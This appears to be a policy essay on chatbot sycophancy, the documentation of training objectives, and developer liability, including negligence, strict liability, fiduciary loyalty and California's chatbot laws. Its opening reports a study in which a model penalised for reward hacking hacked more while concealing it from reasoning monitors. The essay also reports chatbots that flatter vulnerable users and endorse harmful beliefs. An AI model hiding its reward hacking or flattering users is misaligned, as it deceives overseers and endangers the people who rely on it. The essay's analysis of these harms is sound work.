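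*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while language about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before.

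An engineer could have recorded in good faith that this run penalised reward hacking. Anyone who checked the record by counting how often the model mentioned hacking would have seen an improvement, although the model was hacking more often. The same could happen with sycophancy if a developer penalised the words that usually accompany flattery and the model learned to flatter in other words.

Developers could reduce this risk by having the training software write part of the record, including which text each reward model receives. That would reveal many differences between the plan and the code, but people could still fail to recognise an error in the record, so someone also has to test what the model does.

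Readers can infer little about the traits an objective will produce, even from an accurate description of it. Nobody could have deduced the Meta chatbot's goodbyes from the weight on hearts. Gilbert and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by asking developers, where applicable, to compare the behaviours that arise under different specifications, as Meta did in its trial of three weights.

These comparisons are expensive for a large model, and a cheaper trial on a small model may miss traits that appear only in the large one. They also reveal only what somebody thinks to measure, so a record of standard test scores alone would have missed how Williams and colleagues' chatbot treated vulnerable users.

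### Candour, confidentiality and audit

An entry headed "expected failures" would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Jurors in Los Angeles read Meta's internal plans for attracting children, and any company can imagine jurors reading its own forecast of sycophancy. Its lawyers may then advise engineers to write something bland or, worse, not to run a test whose result they would have to record. This is probably the most serious practical objection to the proposal, because a record that people write with a lawsuit in mind will not help anyone make a decision.

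The law already limits how much a company can gain from silence. A company that tested for a trait and acted on the results can use its records to show that it took reasonable care. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a company's failure to disclose evidence also counts against it. But these incentives matter most to a company that expects to be sued, and an engineer deciding how frankly to describe a doubt may think mainly about bad publicity.

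Companies could file records of their training objectives confidentially with a regulator, which could then compare companies that would never show one another their weights. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosure "behind closed doors", and argues that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public disclosure does. A family whose child became ill would also gain little from a record they can't see.

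Legislators could instead protect only some parts of the record. American hospitals can report errors to patient safety organisations under a 2005 federal law that generally keeps those reports out of court, while the patient's medical records remain available as evidence. A similar law could shield an engineer's forecast of what might go wrong, but not the weights, the test results or the decision to release. Deciding what to protect would be hard, because a forecast is also the best evidence of what the company foresaw. Protecting it would make engineers more candid, but it would also make negligence harder to prove.

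Outside audits address both the accuracy of the documentation and the company's wish for secrecy. An auditor with access to the training system could check that the recorded weights match the ones in use, confirm which text each penalty covers, and rerun tests on the released model. The company could then publish the auditor's conclusions and keep the formula private. The BlenderBot report had to leave entries blank even with the developers' help, which shows why access matters more than goodwill. Auditors also need to be independent of the company they examine, which is difficult if it chooses and pays them. The audit required by Meta's settlement with the American states may be an early test of how much an outsider can learn.

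## What accountability developers should carry

What developers owe to the people their systems affect depends on why developers should be responsible at all, because different reasons support different duties. A record of a training objective would not settle what they owe, even if an auditor confirmed every entry.

### Four reasons to look to the developer

The developer's control over the objective supports a duty to choose the user signals and weights carefully and to explain those choices. It doesn't justify holding the developer liable for every bad reply, because nobody controls a model's exact words.

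The developer also holds the evidence, because it can compare millions of conversations before and after an update, while a user sees one conversation at a time. This access supports duties to test, monitor and keep records, and it justifies the EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence. But it doesn't justify holding a developer liable for a harm that no reasonable search would have found.

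A company's profit from its chatbot is one argument for strict liability. If the company earns money because people keep coming back, it seems fair that it should bear the losses of the few whom the chatbot injures. Profit also gives the company a reason to put its own interests before its users', which is an argument for a duty of loyalty. But profit alone is a weak argument, because users benefit from chatbots too, and a free model from a loss-making laboratory can flatter people just as harmfully.

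The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For sycophancy, that is usually the developer, who can protect every user with one change to a reward. Without that change, each user would have to treat every compliment with suspicion. Calabresi's argument supports holding developers liable for traits they could have prevented at reasonable cost. Sometimes it supports holding someone else liable, such as a toy company that puts a chatbot meant for adults into a doll.

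### A duty to test and monitor

Negligence law requires reasonable care, which for a system trained on user signals depends mainly on what the developer should have looked for. A sensible duty would require the developer to check for the known side effects of each signal, review the replies that the reward model scores highest, and watch for signs of harm among users after release. If it found a problem, it would also have to delay or withdraw the update.

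A general duty of this kind can cover traits that nobody has thought of yet. California lawmakers considered one in SB 1119, a 2026 law on chatbots that children use. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), earlier versions of the bill required operators, meaning whoever makes a chatbot available, to ensure that it did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), drops that duty. Operators must still assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, but they have to mitigate only the risks "identified" in the assessment. A less thorough assessment may therefore leave an operator with fewer risks to mitigate. Public prosecutors can act against a poor assessment, but an injured child can't sue over one under this law.

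The law rightly requires an operator that relied solely on public benchmarks to justify running no other evaluations. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot can do well on such benchmarks and still mistreat vulnerable users.

A developer may say that monitoring for slow harms would cost too much. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, a philosophical paper on what developers owe to users, Lange (2026) proposes that outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer check this claim, with access to its data and cost models and the freedom to publish what they find. Lange also acknowledges a drawback of monitoring, since a company must watch its users more closely to detect harms they can't see.

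### When a test is worth its cost

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the size of the loss. Jurors seldom do this calculation, but by Hand's rule a company could justify skipping a test only if it believed the test would cost at least as much as the expected loss.

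The following figures are invented. A sycophancy check costs $2 million, the chatbot has 100 million users, and each serious harm costs $1 million. If the check lowers each user's risk of serious harm by Δp, it pays for itself when

100,000,000 × Δp × $1,000,000 > $2,000,000,

which means when Δp is greater than 1 in 50 million. In other words, a check that costs two cents per user has to prevent more than two serious harms among all of them.

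This calculation is too simple, because a check prevents harm only if it finds the problem and managers act on it. A false alarm can also delay a good update. Suppose the check detects a harmful update half the time, managers hold back half of the harmful updates it detects, and the expected cost of false alarms is $1 million. The check then saves an average of $250,000 for each person the update would seriously harm, and costs $3 million in total. It is worth the cost only if the update would seriously harm more than 12 people, or about one user in 8 million, which is six times the first threshold but still very low.

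Nobody has measured whether a sycophantic update harms more than 1 in 50 million users, and an A/B test couldn't show it. With a million users in each group, an extra risk of that size would cause an average of 0.02 extra harms, which is far too few to detect.

A developer could instead estimate the rate in steps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one user in 10,000 tells the chatbot about a dangerous false belief. An update raises the share of these beliefs that the chatbot endorses from 20% to 40%, and one extra endorsement in 1,000 leads to serious harm. Among 100 million users, 10,000 mention such a belief, the chatbot endorses 2,000 more of their beliefs than before, and two users come to serious harm as a result, which is the break-even point in the simple calculation.

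The company can estimate the first two numbers from its own logs and tests, but the third requires medical research. If the true figure were ten times higher, the update would harm 20 people, and if it were ten times lower, the update would probably harm no one.

This uncertainty is a poor excuse for skipping the check. A company that skips it is assuming, without data, that the update would seriously harm fewer than one user in many millions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so the simple threshold would have been one in 250 million, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have been confident of a rate that low. For a chatbot with 100,000 users, the same check would have to prevent harm to more than one user in 50,000, and a court could reasonably accept a cheaper check.

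### Strict liability for the remaining harm

Strict liability would compensate a user injured by a trait that careful testing had missed. It also influences decisions that courts would find hard to judge. Jurors can understand whether a company ran a sycophancy test, but they would struggle to decide whether giving heart reactions a weight of 0.1 was careless when 0.05 was available. A company that expects to pay for injuries whether or not it was careless has a reason to work out which weight is safer.

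The incentive weakens as victims' chances of winning compensation fall. Many people will never realise that a chatbot's flattery contributed to their harm, and others will fail to prove it. If one victim in ten obtained compensation, a company that cared only about its own liability would find the $2 million check worthwhile only if it prevented more than 20 harms, instead of more than two. Strict liability would also do nothing about small harms to many people. A regulator that can fine a company for failing to test avoids both problems, because it doesn't have to find a victim.

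Strict liability is easiest to defend for physical injury and serious mental illness that result from a well-known trait such as sycophancy. For an unexpected behaviour like the Meta chatbot's goodbyes, it would compensate victims but give engineers little guidance.

### A duty of loyalty

Compensation under either of these rules depends on an injury. Lange argues that a developer can wrong its users before any injury occurs, by making decisions about them under a conflict of interest. The idea comes from fiduciary law, which governs people such as trustees who exercise judgement over someone else's interests. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from breaks her duty even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary could not rely on her judgement.

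In Lange's view, developers of AI assistants are in a similar position. They have continuing control over matters central to users' welfare, users can't adequately protect themselves against the developers' choices, and people come to rely on the assistant over time. The relationship becomes fiduciary when the developer undertakes to act for the user, which it does by building an assistant that seems attentive and concerned and so invites reliance. This can apply to a general-purpose chatbot if someone has used it for months and confided in it.

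The step from design to undertaking can be challenged. A friendly shop assistant also seems attentive, and customers know that the shop pays her. But few people confide in a shop assistant for months, and customers can usually inspect what she sells. The argument is therefore persuasive for companionship and health advice, but less so for fixing spreadsheets. Lange partly allows for this by holding that the same duties require more as reliance deepens.

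A loyal developer would not have to give up user signals. Lange distinguishes between three kinds of measure:

- Feedback that tracks benefit to users creates no conflict, and loyalty requires developers to optimise for it.
- Satisfaction measures are imperfect proxies, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the measure is failing and leaves it alone because a correction would cost engagement.
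- Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a true conflict of interest, because they connect decisions about users to the developer's own gain.

Fiduciary law requires people to eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement, and if that isn't possible, they must stop the conflicted activity. To neutralise the conflict, Lange would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how to train and evaluate the model. Developers would also keep an audit trail, make specific people answerable for decisions, and submit their training to independent review, with "documented justification for choices that prioritise engagement over user-relevant outcomes".

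Meta's experiment shows what such a justification would have to address. The moderate version received about 97 more hearts per million replies than the baseline. It also produced 14 more safety violations per 1,000 test prompts, and annotators would have preferred the baseline's replies about 52% of the time. Before releasing it, someone would have to write down why this trade-off was good for users as well as for Meta. There might be a good reason, such as hearts reflecting a pleasure in conversation that annotators overlook. Saying that users liked the replies would not be enough, because the reward was meant to increase exactly that.

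Such documents can become a formality, and Lange warns that developers may claim compliance while leaving the conflict intact. Separating teams doesn't help much if the conflict is in the objective. An engineer who never speaks to the growth team still trains the model to bring people back if return visits are part of the reward. Lange concludes that a company that can't separate engagement from its optimisation must stop. Few companies would accept that rule voluntarily, and courts would have to stretch existing fiduciary law a long way to impose it.

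The theory also poses a problem for developers who want to reduce flattery. Lange's fiduciary owes good faith as well as loyalty, care and candour, and good faith limits a developer's acceptable reasons for changing an assistant that people already rely on. Under this duty, a developer that makes its assistant push back more purely because it thinks this is better for users exceeds its authority, even if it is right. Lange exempts changes made for genuine legal or safety reasons, but would otherwise ask for a stronger justification and, if possible, a choice of settings.

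But Lange also holds that flattery itself breaches candour, and a developer should not need permission to stop misleading people. Good faith makes more sense as protection for users' choice of style, such as warmth or brevity, than for false agreement.

### Direct limits on objectives

Legislators could also forbid certain objectives. California came close with *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of, among other things, putting validation of a child's beliefs above factual accuracy or the child's safety. The bill also covered chatbots foreseeably capable of optimising engagement in a way that overrides their safety guardrails. To show the danger, the legislature's analysts quoted one of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, in which a chatbot urges a recovering addict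 to take methamphetamine.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying that it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots. The objection was sound given the bill's wording. Any language model is foreseeably capable of validating a false belief at some point, so the bill in effect required that models never do so. Industry groups added that accuracy often depends on context, giving the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa. Newsom instead signed SB 243, which does not regulate objectives.

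Lawmakers tried again in 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026) analyses a draft bill that defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The words "or effect" would have covered a trait that nobody intended. But to prove that effect, a prosecutor would have needed engagement data that only the company has.

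SB 1119, the parallel bill that became law, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving a child "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", discouraging breaks or encouraging emotional reliance. Its rule on flattery does not mention engagement. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and children can sue for actual harm. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, which supported the bill (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

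A rule against excessive praise is easier to enforce than a ban on an objective, because anyone with a transcript can check for it. But a chatbot can endorse a delusion without praising anyone, and the rule would still let a company train the chatbot to win users' approval as long as it didn't praise them excessively.

The law's privacy rules come closest to limiting training. An operator may use a child's personal information only as necessary to provide or maintain the service, protect safety or security, or comply with the law. On a strict reading, that would stop a company from training a reward model on children's hearts and thumbs-ups. The company could reply that such training maintains the service, or that it had removed everything that identified the children.

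Under AB 1709, which Newsom signed the same day, a social media company must either turn away children under 16 or give them a version without features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. An April draft of the bill, California Legislature's *AB 1709* (2026), defined an addictive feature partly by whether its maker intended to maximise engagement and partly by whether it foreseeably leads to compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto, arguing that the bill's definition was broad enough to ban under-16s from social media entirely.

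State attorneys general have asked for more than any of these laws requires. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They defined a sycophantic output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering people or validating their doubts "in ways that were not intended" (Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 Other AGs Turn to AI Execs in Face of Trump EO*). That definition expressly covers emergent traits. They also wrote that such outputs have harmed people with no prior vulnerabilities (letter, Iowa Attorney General's copy), which is a reason to protect adults as well as children.

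The attorneys general also told the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*. This resembles Lange's separation of teams. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force. But the attorneys general warned that sycophantic outputs might already create liability under state laws on warnings and defective products, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025).

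Regulators elsewhere have come closer to regulating the objective itself. In preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, the European Commission said the company needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time and adapting its recommender system. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would forbid providers from making user addiction or dependence a design goal, though a provider could comply in good faith and still cause dependence by accident.

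To cover emergent traits, a limit has to apply to what a company measures and rewards, regardless of what anyone intended. For example, for any chatbot open to children, a law could bar companies from using time spent or return visits as a reward or as a reason to release a model. An auditor could check compliance. This law would not cover rewards based on thumbs-ups, so companies would still need to test for flattery.

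### What these duties might cost

User signals help developers find faults in their products. A thumbs-down, for example, can reveal a needless refusal that no paid annotator would have come across. Chatbots also benefit people. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support. Participants valued the low cost, immediate replies and lack of judgement. These benefits are a good argument against banning all learning from users, but a weaker one for using their reactions as a reward, because a company can read every thumbs-down and fix the faults without training a model to please users.

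Liability that depends on knowledge may discourage testing. Under SB 1119, an operator that finds excessive flattery and releases the chatbot anyway risks the higher penalty for an intentional violation. Lange argues that a developer that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look has already breached its duty of care. The same applies to a company that designs its system so that it can't see the harm and then cites users' privacy, if privacy was not its real reason. Legislators can remove most of the incentive to avoid testing by making tests compulsory.

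A fixed cost is harder for small developers to bear. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, made this complaint about AB 2023. SB 1119 exempts operators with revenue below $500 million from independent audits until 2032. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up can have millions of teenage users long before it earns that much. The number of users would be a better measure, because the expected harm in the negligence calculation grows with it.

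"Engagement" is hard to define in law. The word covers both a teenager who can't stop scrolling and a student who returns every day to a language course. A definition that depends on intent is easy to escape, since a company can describe the same return visits as "long-term satisfaction". A definition that depends on compulsive use requires proof of harm, which is difficult to measure. Legislators could avoid the word by listing minutes, sessions, messages and return visits instead. Because some uses of these measures are harmless, requiring companies to justify using them suits adults' products better than a ban.

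Adults may also want an agreeable chatbot. Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants worried about dependency or one-sided validation but kept using chatbots anyway. However, several had stopped therapy because of barriers such as cost, and one wished for a person to talk to instead of a bot. Their choice shows that a chatbot was better than their alternatives, not that they preferred a flattering chatbot to a candid one.

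A developer could in principle make a model warm without making it falsely agree with users, since a friendly tone was not what distorted participants' judgement in Cheng and colleagues' study. But the two are hard to separate in practice. Vecchione and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm makes them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users reveal that they are vulnerable. A developer that sells a warm model therefore has more reason than others to test for sycophancy.

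### Businesses that build on a model, and users who sabotage it

Many companies offer chatbots that run on someone else's model. Lange assigns duties according to control, so whoever sets the training objective owes loyalty in setting it, and whoever monitors and revises the product owes care and good faith. SB 1119 instead places its duties on the operator. A tutoring company that rents a sycophantic model would have to keep the model from flattering children, even though the company can't change the reward that taught it to flatter.

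It is still fair to hold the tutoring company partly responsible, because it can write instructions for the model, test the result or choose another supplier. The developer should answer for traits the model had on delivery, and should warn its customers about those it knows of. If the tutoring company then fine-tunes the model to lengthen lessons, it has set its own objective and should answer for the results. An injured pupil can't tell which company caused the trait, so the pupil should be able to sue both and leave them to divide the damages. SB 1119 leaves room for this by preserving duties under other laws. For models that people download and run themselves, Lange leaves open who owes what.

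Users who deliberately manipulate feedback are usually anonymous, and few could pay for the damage. The developer can limit how much any one account influences training and can test for strange changes before release. A developer that took reasonable precautions would not be negligent, but under strict liability it would still pay the victim and could try to recover the money from those users.

### A feed, a heart reward and a flattering update

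| | Engagement-ranked feed | Meta's heart-trained chatbot | GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Strong case if the company ignored signs of compulsive use | Weak case, since Meta tested and nobody is known to have suffered | Strong case, since OpenAI ran no sycophancy test |
| Strict liability | Section 230 and causation are obstacles | Nothing to pay without an injury | Payment for any injury a user can prove |
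| Loyalty | Outside Lange's account | Meta must justify a signal it chose partly for retention | OpenAI must justify a release that relied on return visits |
| Direct limits | Well suited to children's feeds | Little effect under existing laws | Limits on flattering children would apply |

Lange's theory does not apply to feeds, because it covers only assistants that invite reliance, not digital platforms in general. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed a broader approach, which would treat online services as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen object, among other things, that the label might displace stronger measures. Leaving feeds out is odd in one way, since few companies have a plainer conflict of interest than one that sells its users' attention, but feeds aren't presented as advisers.

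Negligence fits feeds better, as the verdict for Kaley showed. Legislators can also set limits for children that bind every competitor, whereas the states' settlement with Meta binds only that company. A federal judge entered the settlement as a court judgment on 26 August 2026, which gave Meta six months to make the product changes (PPC Land).

On the published facts, Meta would owe no compensation under any of the four approaches for the chatbot trained on users' heart reactions, because its extra goodbyes injured nobody. Han and colleagues also compared several weights and measured safety separately, which is substantial evidence of reasonable care.

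Loyalty is more demanding. Hearts measure satisfaction, but Meta chose them partly because they correlated with retention, so the choice falls somewhere between a question of competence and a conflict of interest. The researchers' decision to tolerate the reward model's bias against proper refusals looks more like imperfect care than disloyalty, because nothing in their paper suggests they were protecting engagement. A ban on using return visits as a reward would not have covered this case, because Meta used retention only to choose hearts as the signal.

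The April 2025 update to GPT-4o looks bad under all four approaches. OpenAI omitted an inexpensive test for a known side effect and based its decision to release the update partly on return visits. It also gave users no advance notice, which candour requires for a material change. SB 1119 would have required OpenAI to assess the risks to children before release if the update "materially" changed the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI might have argued that the update did not, because the company expected the changes to be subtle.

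The approaches disagree about OpenAI's next decision, to restore an older version that it knew was also sycophantic. In a negligence case, a court would weigh that version's gains in areas such as coding against the likely harm, and OpenAI might win. Loyalty gives no clear answer. OpenAI was apparently serving its users, but those who got better code were mostly not those at risk from flattery, and Lange leaves conflicts between groups of users to later work. A limit on flattering children would rule out this trade-off for them, regardless of the coding gains.

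Strict liability is the best rule for this decision. Under it, OpenAI could have kept the more capable model but would have had to compensate anyone who could prove that the flattery had injured them.
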